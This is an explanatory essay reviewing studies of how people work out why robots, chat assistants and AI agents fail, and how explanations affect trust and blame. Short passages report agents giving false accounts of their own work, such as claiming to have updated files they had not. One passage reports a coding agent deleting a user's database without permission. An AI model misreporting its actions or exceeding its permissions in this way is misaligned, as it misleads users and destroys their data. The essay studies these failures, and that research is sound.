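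Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, watched the robot act on what it had learned so far, or got no guidance. Only naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour, raising its quality by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the other two, quality fell by 0.016 and 0.018. Watching the robot's flawed behaviour was no more useful than getting no guidance, even though participants knew everything the robot was supposed to do.

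The gain was small, and it depended partly on a learning rule that gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the feature the robot named. The robot always named the right feature, and the participants had moderate experience with robots. Everyone started from the same flawed demonstrations, so participants were again correcting mistakes they hadn't made themselves.

In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) gave people feedback on their own demonstrations in a driving simulator. The feedback significantly reduced two kinds of flaw in their driving, and the robot learned new tasks better as a result (p = 0.045). This suggests that people can correct their own teaching when software identifies the flaw, though it doesn't show that they could have identified it themselves.

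### A pupil that only watches

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to work out more of this for themselves. The researchers asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that differ in shape, colour and size. In each of up to 25 lessons, a person placed three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, not the text. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different shapes taught it that shapes can be unique.

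A separate program, the "supervisor", used a language model to compare what the person had meant to teach with what the robot had learned. It then computed a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the person intended / all learned concepts)

The mismatch score is also 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose someone wants to teach "large" but places three small tokens. The robot learns only "small", which the person didn't intend, so the score is 1 − 0/1 = 1. If the person had intended "small", the score would be 0.

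The paper's example of a partial match doesn't fit this formula. The person intends to teach different shapes and colours, but two of the tokens have the same shape, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, because everything the robot learned was intended. To get 0.5, one would have to divide by the number of intended concepts.

Fifty people got feedback based on the mismatch, averaged over their lessons so far. Another 50 found out only whether the robot had learned anything in the last lesson, and 50 got no feedback from the supervisor. Everyone saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson.

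| Feedback | Concepts taught, out of 13 | "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) | "The robot has visual limitations" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 10.52 | 2.06 | 3.70 |
| Whether the robot learned | 9.54 | 2.24 | 3.60 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 | 3.82 |

People who got mismatch feedback taught significantly more than those who got no feedback. Their advantage over people who were told only whether a lesson had worked is doubtful. It barely reached significance in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that mismatch feedback can't be worse. In an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.10.

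Richter and colleagues suggest that mismatch feedback works because it doesn't reward lucky accidents. Without it, a person who tries to teach "large" and accidentally teaches "small" would get praise and might keep a wrong theory of how the robot learns. They also conclude that the feedback improved people's understanding, but their evidence is mainly that people taught more. Participants didn't feel they understood the robot, whichever feedback they got. Those with mismatch feedback rated the statement "I know how the supervisor's score is calculated" only 1.78 out of 5.

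Of all the results from these experiments, the last column comes closest to showing whether people recognize their own mistakes. The virtual robot had no camera that could fail, so when a lesson taught it nothing, or the wrong thing, the cause was the user's choice of tokens. Yet people in all three groups leaned towards agreeing that the robot had visual limitations. Many of them apparently suspected something like a sensor fault when the problem was their own teaching, and the mismatch feedback did little to change that. This evidence is only suggestive, because some people may have meant just that the robot could see the tokens but not read their explanations.

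Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, found another sign that people don't readily revise their teaching. They paid 100 online workers according to how well the workers trained an image recognizer with photographs of objects around them. After testing the recognizer, the workers could train it again, and most used the same strategy as before. Their tests had included little variation and few difficult cases, so many workers may not have seen it fail.

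### Who could say "it was my mistake"?

The table shows whose input could have caused the failures in the main experiments, and what the researchers asked.

| Study | Whose input could be at fault | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues, message sorter | Their own labels | Why a sorter would choose a folder, in prepared examples |
| Kulesza and colleagues, music recommender | Their own settings | Which setting would achieve a goal |
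| Ramaraj and colleagues | Another person's instruction | Why the robot failed |
| Thierauf and colleagues | Nobody's, as the gripper was jammed | How far they would rely on the robot |
| Peng and colleagues | The researchers' task | Which property caused the failure and whether it should matter |
| Richter and colleagues | Their own lessons | How well they understood the robot, and whether its vision was limited |

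In three of these studies, people could have caused the failures they saw and were free to conclude that they had. The researchers didn't ask them directly whether they had, so nobody knows how often they would have been right. The best evidence that non-experts can recognize faulty teaching comes from people who judged someone else's teaching, such as that of the mentor in the Rosie study or the teacher in the videos of Johnny, the robot that recognized only markers. People may find it harder to see the same mistake in their own teaching.

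*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks over several visits. The researchers will compare how well participants think the robot performs with how well it actually performs, but they don't plan to ask who caused a failure.

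The message sorter would be a good system for testing whether people recognise their own labelling mistakes. After someone has labelled 50 messages, researchers could secretly move a few to the wrong folder and leave the person's own mistakes in place. They could then ask the person whether each wrong prediction was their own fault or the software's. The answers would show how often people overlook their own mistakes and how often they accept blame for mistakes they didn't make.

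## Chat assistants and AI agents

EluciDebug could show Maria which word had caused a message to go to the wrong folder. A chat assistant has no similar list of words to show her. It runs on a language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and its answer can depend on anything in the conversation. An AI agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as searching a website or changing a calendar, and the result of each action is added to the text the model uses to choose the next one.

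Suppose that on Wednesday 2 December, Maria asks an agent to move her dentist appointment to "next Friday". She means the 11th, but the agent books the 4th. Her request may have been too vague, since some people use "next Friday" for the coming Friday, or she may have forgotten to say that she is away on the 4th. Both would be instruction faults. The model may be bad at working out dates, which is a training flaw. Or the calendar software may have returned the wrong week, giving the agent false information as a broken camera does to a robot. Any of these faults, alone or together, would leave the same wrong entry in her calendar.

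Comparing occasions is also less helpful than it was with the robot, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same request. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next without any change to the system. It adds that a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

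To find out where an error came from, someone has to look at the execution trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, decided and did. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight search tool that correctly returns a fare of $5,000, which the model misreports as $1,000. The user would have read the same answer if the tool had returned $1,000 by mistake.

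### The agent's account of its own error

Maria could ask the agent what went wrong. Its answer may cover what it did and why, and either part can be false.

Someone with access to the trace can check what the agent did. Mittal and colleagues, who ran the survey about noticing agent failures, also collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. In 10.3 per cent of them, the agent had given a false account of its actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. In another 3.1 per cent, the agent was wrong about its tools. One agent said it could not email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. A user who trusted that claim would waste time setting up a connection that already existed. People tend to post about striking failures, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport.

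The reasons an agent gives are harder to check. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that a model's written reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer. This also applies to the reasoning that many agents write into the trace before they act. The trace proves that the agent wrote those words, but they may not explain what it did next. If Maria's agent replies that "next Friday" was ambiguous, the explanation is plausible, but the agent could easily have written the same thing after a calendar fault.

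Li and colleagues therefore tested how systems behaved instead of asking them for reasons. They gave 18 systems the same 19,663 situations from tasks such as household simulations, customer service and web browsing. Each system had to choose the next action and, separately, answer factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of the situations where they chose the wrong action.

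People often respond to a bad answer by repeating the background, but this may not help much. Giving the systems the correct answers to the factual questions raised their accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, with two exceptions. In a simulated household, telling one system what to aim for next added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Most of the systems were fast models that pick from a list of actions without writing anything, so a chat assistant may respond differently. The factual questions may also have missed something relevant.

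### Friction in 249,834 conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations with the chat assistant Claude from April and May 2026. They looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed or blocked the user's progress, including misunderstandings, wrong answers and rounds of clarification. It occurred in 49.7 per cent of conversations. The last column of the table converts the published shares into shares of all conversations:

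| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| Model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The user's part was nearly always a request that left something out. The model's part was mostly a limit on what it could do (28.5 per cent of conversations with friction) or made-up content (8.3 per cent). When both contributed, the model had usually misinterpreted a vague request. The figure of 19.4 per cent therefore understates users' involvement. Vague requests played a part in about 61 per cent of the conversations with friction, and the model played a part in about 81 per cent.

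These shares depend on how the researchers assigned causes. To protect privacy, they never saw the conversations. Clio, an analysis tool made by Claude's developer Anthropic, had a language model read each transcript and state whether the root cause lay with the user, the AI or both. Clio then grouped similar answers, and the researchers worked with the groups. They had tested the instructions for each label on ten conversations from a public collection. The model's labels matched theirs 56 per cent of the time at first, and they rewrote the instructions until the match was perfect. Because they tuned the instructions on those same ten conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others.

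Transcripts do not always contain enough information to identify the cause of a failure. The labelling model could detect a vague request and a wrong answer, but not whether a clearer request would have worked. Its labels also give little information about earlier causes. For example, "made-up content" describes the assistant's output, which could result from a gap in the assistant's training or a document that failed to load.

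Users tried actively to fix the problem in 78.7 per cent of conversations with friction. About half corrected the misunderstanding directly, for instance by supplying a missing file, and 22.3 per cent reworded or repeated their request. The labelling model also judged whether the friction ended productively, in clarification or a better result:

| What the user did | Productive outcome |
|---|---|
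| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| All attempts to find out whether there was a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| All direct corrections | 61.8% |

Rewording did less well. Users who reworded the same request failed in 19.8 per cent of cases, and those who removed an image and tried again failed in 40.4 per cent. This makes sense, because rewording helps only if the wording caused the problem.

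The table doesn't show that Maria should challenge the model whenever something goes wrong. People who corrected a factual error already knew the right answer, so they had an easier problem than someone who only knew that the answer looked odd. The labelling model could also count a conversation as productive if the user ended it happy with a wrong answer.

### What people conclude when an agent stalls

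The conversations came from ordinary chat and excluded Anthropic's agent products. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, while thinking aloud. Most of them used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking Operator as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realize that anything had failed. Many blamed themselves, their computer's security settings, or the website for being incompatible with Operator. One participant suspected "my own ignorance of the platform".

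The first explanation was close to the truth, though Shome and colleagues call these explanations arbitrary. A website that blocks bots is incompatible with Operator, although the researchers write only that anti-bot protection was potentially the reason slide-making sites blocked it. The frozen screen gave users no reason to prefer one explanation over another. A message such as "This website blocks automated visitors" would have told them the cause.

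Some users also believed that their first request had to be perfect. This could make them quick to blame their wording for a failure, even when different wording would not have prevented it. The study did not count how many people blamed themselves. The interviewers also asked users what they thought was happening when an agent got stuck, so some may have come up with a theory only because they were asked.

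The 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues had more settled habits. When they described how they would work differently after a failure they had experienced before, the most common remedy was to change their instructions (36 per cent of remedies). They tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand after it misreported something. One had learned to review every changed line of code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

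These remedies fit the failures well, but the participants had just read a scenario that made clear what the agent had done wrong. Without such help, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure from their own experience. Rewriting the instructions is also the easiest thing for a user to try, so its popularity doesn't show that people thought their instructions had caused the problem. None of these three studies asked people whether their own request or the model had caused a failure and then checked their answers.

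Sometimes the useful remedy is to change the agent's settings rather than the request or the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents and found that what users can see, stop or undo depends on the agent's setup. In one incident, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's database and then admitted that it had done so without permission. The admission was accurate but came too late, and a setting that kept the agent away from the live database would have done more good than any explanation.

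### Developers and non-developers compared

An execution trace contains far more than a frozen screen does, but it is hard to read. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested who can make sense of one. Ten participants were software developers with up to five years of experience, and ten worked in product management, design or data annotation. Each saw three failures of an agent that solves small programming problems, one in each of these forms:

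- The raw trace, which can run to hundreds of lines of messages, tool calls and errors.
- The trace and an explanation from a general language model of the participant's choice, in response to the prompt "Explain why this agent failed and how to fix it".
- A structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, the root cause, the smallest change that would have led to success, and recommended fixes.

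Participants had to explain what went wrong and why, then propose a fix, which two experts rated from 1 to 5.

| | Raw trace | General model | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause correct, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause correct, non-developers | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, developers | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, non-developers | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
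| Quality of fix, developers | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Quality of fix, non-developers | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Developers and non-developers both did significantly better on every measure with the structured report than with the raw trace or the general model's explanation. The raw trace was nearly useless to non-developers. The general model's explanation helped them find the cause, but one complained about such explanations: "I still don't know what to tell my team to change." Compared with the raw trace, the report raised the quality of fixes by 65 per cent for developers and 171 per cent for non-developers. According to the abstract, the report made people 73 per cent more accurate at proposing fixes, but that figure doesn't follow from these results.

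The gap between developers and non-developers in finding the root cause shrank from 24 percentage points with the raw trace to 13 with the report. But a study of 20 people is too small to show that a good report brings non-developers closer to developers. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives the 11-point narrowing a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. Chance could also easily explain why non-developers with the report (76 per cent) did better than developers with a general model (68 per cent).

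Each percentage in the table comes from ten people who each diagnosed one failure. If nine out of ten answer a question correctly, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. Each person also saw a different failure in each form, so a few easy failures could have favoured the report. It is unclear how the answers were scored. Ten right-or-wrong answers can only produce multiples of 10 per cent, so the accuracy figures must include partial credit or combine several questions.

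The report also named the root cause and recommended a fix, so participants could do well by repeating what they had read, as in the robot experiments. A language model classified the failures for these reports and was right about 26 of the 32 Joshi collected. Joshi doesn't give separate results for people who read a report with the wrong cause.

Some of the causes it could assign were symptoms. Of the 32 failures, 18 fell under "exceeded iteration limit without progress", but Joshi had limited the agent to one or two attempts in some runs, so the limit may have been the problem. The report has an advantage because it includes the limit and the quality of the prompt, both of which an operator might be able to change. A general model given only messages and errors may lack this information.

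### Software that looks for the faulty step

Joshi's system assigns a failure to a category, but researchers in automated failure attribution usually want software to find the exact step where a run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as taking the transcript of a failed run, which is a numbered series of outputs from one or more agents, and returning the number of the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure.

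Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the software picks the exact step where the decisive error occurred. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks any step by the agent that made that error. Suppose a search agent produced steps 2, 5 and 9, and the decisive error was in step 5. If the software picks step 9, the run counts toward agent accuracy but not step accuracy.

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs labelled by experts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best original method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Methods have since improved, but in August 2026 Huo and colleagues still described the best models' accuracy at finding the point of failure in long runs as modest. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent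 Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still markedly worse at naming the step than the agent.

Newer benchmarks try to make the correct answer more certain. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But an inserted error can look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that software could use to find the error without understanding the run. It also examined AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors. A classifier that read one turn at a time tied with the language model GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, but only because it was better at finding inserted errors. It was worse at finding natural ones, which are the kind that users encounter.

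Even perfect step accuracy would not help Maria much. Suppose the software correctly reports that her agent went wrong in step 3, when it chose 4 December. She already knew the date was wrong, and she still can't tell whether the cause was her wording, the model's training or the calendar. The software can't identify her wording as the cause, because the task defines every step as an agent's output.

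A developer who gets the same answer can open step 3, read exactly what the model received, and change the instructions, the calendar tool or the model. Maria can only rephrase her request, switch to another agent or move the appointment herself. AgentAudit comes closer to what Maria needs because it can report that a tool failed or that the model made something up, and it can list several causes at once. Nag and colleagues tested it on five language models but did not test whether people could act on its reports.

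### One failure, several valid explanations

There may be no single faulty step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) gives an example in which agents start a task by writing code. One expert thinks writing code at all was the mistake, because the agents should have searched the web first. Another considers the code a reasonable start and blames a different step. Both read the transcript correctly but disagree about what the agents should have done.

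Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. They disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark some reasonable answers as wrong. Deliberately inserting the error doesn't fully solve this, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

Other studies found more agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2 per cent of failed runs on one benchmark and 91.9 per cent on another with much longer runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement between annotators was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators in these studies could still have disagreed often, because agreement between two of three leaves room for the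 third to differ, and people can agree on the worst error in a run while disagreeing about what else contributed to the failure.

In and colleagues also dispute that language models are bad at this task. When they asked models several times, the answers covered many of the explanations that different experts had given. They blame the earlier poor results on benchmarks that accept only one answer. The criticism is fair, but a model that gets several attempts to match several accepted answers will naturally score higher. A developer can work through a list of plausible causes, but Maria would still have to choose one.

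The mistake with her dentist appointment also has several valid explanations. She used an ambiguous phrase, and the agent could have asked which Friday she meant. Someone who thinks users should give exact dates will call this an instruction fault, while someone who thinks a good assistant asks before it moves an appointment will call it a training flaw. Both are right about what happened, and either an exact date or a question from the agent would have prevented the mistake.

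### Running the task again

Experts who label transcripts usually can't test their explanations. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that they can't replace a suspect step with the correct one and regenerate the rest of the run. Maria can't either, but she can repeat the whole task, changing one thing each time.

She first makes her request clearer by asking for "the Friday nine days from today". This can only mean 11 December, but the agent still has to work out the date. If she typed "11 December" instead, she would remove the ambiguity and the calculation together, and a model that is bad at dates would pass the test. If the clearer request also fails, she gives it to an agent that uses another model and the same calendar. She starts a new conversation each time so that the earlier mistake can't influence the answer, and she asks for a proposed date without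 a booking. Here are three invented results, each with ten attempts per column:

| "Next Friday", first model | Clearer request, first model | Clearer request, second model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right | 10 right | Not needed | Instruction fault |
| 4 right | 4 right | 10 right | Training flaw in the first model |
| 4 right | 4 right | 4 right | Something both share, such as the calendar |

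One attempt is too few. In the second row, the first model is right 40 per cent of the time with either wording. If Maria tries the clearer request once, she has a 40 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds she will probably blame her original wording for the failure. Three successes in a row would happen by luck only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so for a dentist appointment, three attempts with each version are a reasonable compromise between one and ten.

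She could also give the original, vague request to the second model. If it asks whether she means the 4th or the 11th, then either a clearer request or a better model would have solved the problem, though she can't tell from this test whether the request or the first model was "really" at fault.

Trying a second model is a weak test because companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models can share a flaw, just as ten robots of the same kind do. If both get the date wrong, the calendar is a likely cause, but the training of both models could also be at fault. A different agent may also come with its own calendar connection and hidden instructions, in which case Maria has changed three things at once, including the model. Because she asked only for a proposed date, she hasn't tested the part of the software that makes the booking. If every proposal is right and the entry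 in her calendar is still wrong, she should check that part next.

*CARE* (2026) describes a system that companies can use to find out why a customer-service agent failed. The system replays failed cases, where feasible, and varies the model, the written instructions and the tools independently. This prevents the company from retraining a model to work around a broken tool. When the replays don't isolate a cause, the system records several causes or marks the cause as unknown.

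## Trust and blame after a failure is explained

Once Maria knows why the agent booked the wrong Friday, she has to decide whether to let it book her next appointment. A good explanation could show her which tasks are safe to hand over. It could also just make her more forgiving, so that she trusts the agent more without getting any better at predicting its mistakes.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that explanations can make people too forgiving. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own verdict. Some students learned why the aid might make mistakes. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, gives the example that shading from a tree can look like a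 person and cause a false alarm.

The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing why made them trust and rely on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

### When a reason becomes an excuse

The sentence about trees could have helped the students. If shadows cause false alarms, a student should follow the aid on open ground and use her own eyes where there are trees. In this invented example, she looks at 100 slides, 40 of them with tree shadows, and is right 75 per cent of the time without help:

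| | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's correct answers on 60 slides without shadows | 57 | 48 |
| Aid's correct answers on 40 slides with shadows | 22 | 12 |
| Her score if she ignores the aid | 75 | 75 |
| Her score if she always follows it | 79 | 60 |
| Her score if she follows it only where there are no shadows | 87 | 78 |

If she uses the explanation to decide when to follow the aid, she does better with both the good aid and the poor one. If she takes it as general reassurance and always follows the aid, she gets 4 more slides right with the good aid and 15 fewer with the poor one. Her overall reliance rises in both cases, so a rise in reliance can't show whether she understood the explanation or only felt reassured by it.

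The sentence is equally true of the poor aid and the good one, so she can't learn from it how often the aid is wrong. But she can use it to excuse every mistake she sees. She can blame a false alarm on the trees and keep her good opinion of the aid, even if there was no tree on that slide.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. The robot then blamed its own integrity, its ability or something external, or gave no reason. Blaming something external restored the most trust, and blaming its integrity restored the least. That is the right reaction if the external cause is real, because a robot that drove around a spill is as reliable as it was before. But if a company chose explanations by how much trust they restored, its robots would always blame something external, and their explanations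 would be useless for finding the cause.

People can also be told how often a system errs instead of why. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this with a system that recognizes military targets. People who knew the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who didn't, but they trusted it equally whether the rate was low or high. That was reasonable because the low-rate and high-rate versions were equally reliable overall. But the rate should have affected which reports people believed. If a system often raises false alarms and rarely misses a target, its alarms deserve less trust than its all-clears. A single trust rating can't show whether people made that distinction.

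### Who gets the blame

An explanation can also change whom people blame. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which nurses blamed their co-workers for disturbing a hospital delivery robot when it behaved inexplicably. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, also started from observations of a hospital delivery robot, then ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour.

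When a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed other participants less, but not the robot. The explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

This counts somewhat against the worry about excuses, since the robot's explanation did not reduce the blame people placed on it. In the nurses' case, such an explanation might have prevented some unfair accusations. But blaming other people less is an improvement only if they were not at fault. If a colleague had left a trolley in the robot's way, the nurse who blamed her colleague was right, and an explanation that changed her mind would have misled her.

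The way a robot is described before a failure can change who gets blamed for it. According to a summary from NC State, the researchers' university, participants in Furlough and colleagues' experiment, *Attributing Blame to Robots*, usually blamed the human for an error. They usually blamed the robot instead if they had been told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. The word "autonomous" is relevant to who was in control, but it doesn't help people work out whether the cause was a dirty lens or a gap in the training.

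*Explanations and trust* (2023) separates the effect of a robot's unexpected behaviour from the effect of explaining it. The 148 participants watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human teammate debriefed, and the robot's account of the detour differed between four groups of participants. People held the robot more responsible, and the human less, after the detour than before it. The detour itself seems to have caused this shift, so the shift is not evidence that explanations lead people to hold robots more responsible.

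Trust fell after the detour too, as did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. They fell least when the robot explained the detour by describing what it had noticed around it. This smaller drop may be appropriate, because leaving a planned path can be the right decision. But participants only watched and gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have sent the robot on another search.

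In an experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, 55 people worked in pairs to carry a weighted box along a path, and something surprising happened to some of the pairs. People who had no surprise tended to blame themselves for the bad result, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In a computer game the researchers cite, where a person and a machine steered a ball together, players instead blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won.

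The partner in that experiment was human, and people may be less polite about a robot. But some users of AI agents also blamed themselves, attributing a frozen screen to their own ignorance. An explanation therefore needs to tell users the actual cause, both when they blame the machine for a vague request and when they blame themselves for a blocked website.

Trust can also change without a change in blame. Pairs who had a surprise trusted their partner more than pairs who had none, but they didn't differ in how much they blamed themselves or their partner. A study that measures only blame therefore can't show how trust will change.

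### Repeated failures and attempts at repair

Research on trust repair tests how a machine can regain trust after a failure. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) concludes that telling people about a failure is important for calibrating their trust, regardless of when they are told. Many such studies use ratings, but trust guides reliance without completely determining it, as Lee and See (2004) point out in *Trust in Automation*.

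Webb and colleagues tested the effect of giving a reason in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, the player's robot teammate declined to help with a fire. Half the players read "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. It came back after 30 seconds in both versions. These are the average trust ratings, from 1 to 10:

| | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
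|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Reading the reason did not prevent players' trust from dropping, but by the end, those who had read it had almost completely regained their trust in the robot. They trusted it significantly more than the other players did (p = 0.026).

By contrast, a longer questionnaire before and after the game gives little reason to think that the explanation helped. Trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, by 6.35 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who got a reason. Webb and colleagues nevertheless count this as further evidence for the explanation, because only the larger drop was statistically significant.

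The players could not see the evacuation, so a robot that wasn't evacuating anyone could have sent the same message and would probably have regained just as much trust. "I'm busy" is also rather rude, so some of the difference may come from tone. The game was also a weak test of reliance, because players could call the robot only for particular tasks and had to use it for some of the fires.

The puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the same failure recurs. Eighteen people saw one type of failure three times, while 36 saw the robot freeze, misplace a piece and fail to grip a piece, once each. Three different failures should arguably damage trust more, because they suggest that the robot is generally unreliable, whereas three failed grips suggest a single cause, such as a bad gripper.

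Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. After that, the two groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.36). Repeated failures of one type did less harm to perceived intelligence, but only after the second failure. The paper's abstract claims less harm to both trust and perceived intelligence, which is broader than the results support.

The robot's response to one failure affected how much people trusted it after the next, so a message can affect trust beyond the failure it describes. But people rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed as a whole, so someone who had correctly concluded that only the gripper was bad could not report that in the ratings. People also could not choose to rely on the robot less, because it placed its own four pieces regardless of what they thought of it.

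Explanations may stop repairing trust if failures continue. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to repair trust fully. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded.

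People can miss out on the benefits of robots they have given up on, as the researchers in Wadley's article worry. But fully restoring trust is a strange goal when a robot has just failed three times. An explanation should restore trust completely only if it gives people good reason to believe that the cause is gone or never lay with the robot.

Violette and colleagues measured something closer to reliance, because their 326 participants bet money on whether a robot arm would put a bottle in the bin. The robot gave no explanations, so the study shows only what people concluded from watching. The table gives the average change in their confidence in the robot, on the scale from −5 to +5, after a video of one failure:

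| What the robot did | Change |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), and many viewers thought the thermos video showed a success. If the pattern is real, it is slightly worrying, because a robot that bins a stapler instead of a bottle may have a training flaw that will also affect other objects, whereas a robot that fumbles one grip may just have been unlucky.

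Trust came back quickly without any explanation. After watching two videos of the robot succeeding, 95 per cent of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although nobody had told them it had been fixed. One participant wrote that the error from the first attempt "has been resolved". Two successes are some evidence of this, but a robot that still failed one time in four would succeed twice in a row 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

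After seeing the stapler go into the bin, another participant believed the robot could move things but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item". The trust ratings don't separate these two judgments, and the participant's next bet couldn't either, because it was a single bet on the whole task.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A chat assistant often explains its answer before anyone knows the answer is wrong. A convincing explanation can then stop the user from noticing the failure.

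Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They first published the work as *The Persuasion Paradox*, and concluded that language model explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors in the visual puzzles. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post that compares this version with a later one, gives the figures behind the claim:

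| Visual puzzles | Explanation from a language model | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Recovered when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% |

The August 2026 revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, is more cautious. The differences in recovery between the four kinds of AI support are not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so the gap between 16.2 and 37.5 per cent could be chance. But with only about 20 people in each group, the study can't rule out a real difference either.

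Even if the gap is real, the explanation can be a better choice than the probability. People with explanations recovered from fewer errors, but they also rejected good advice less often. If both groups kept the rates in the table, people with explanations would get more puzzles right overall whenever the AI was right more than about 72 per cent of the time. The explanation would still be the worse choice where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

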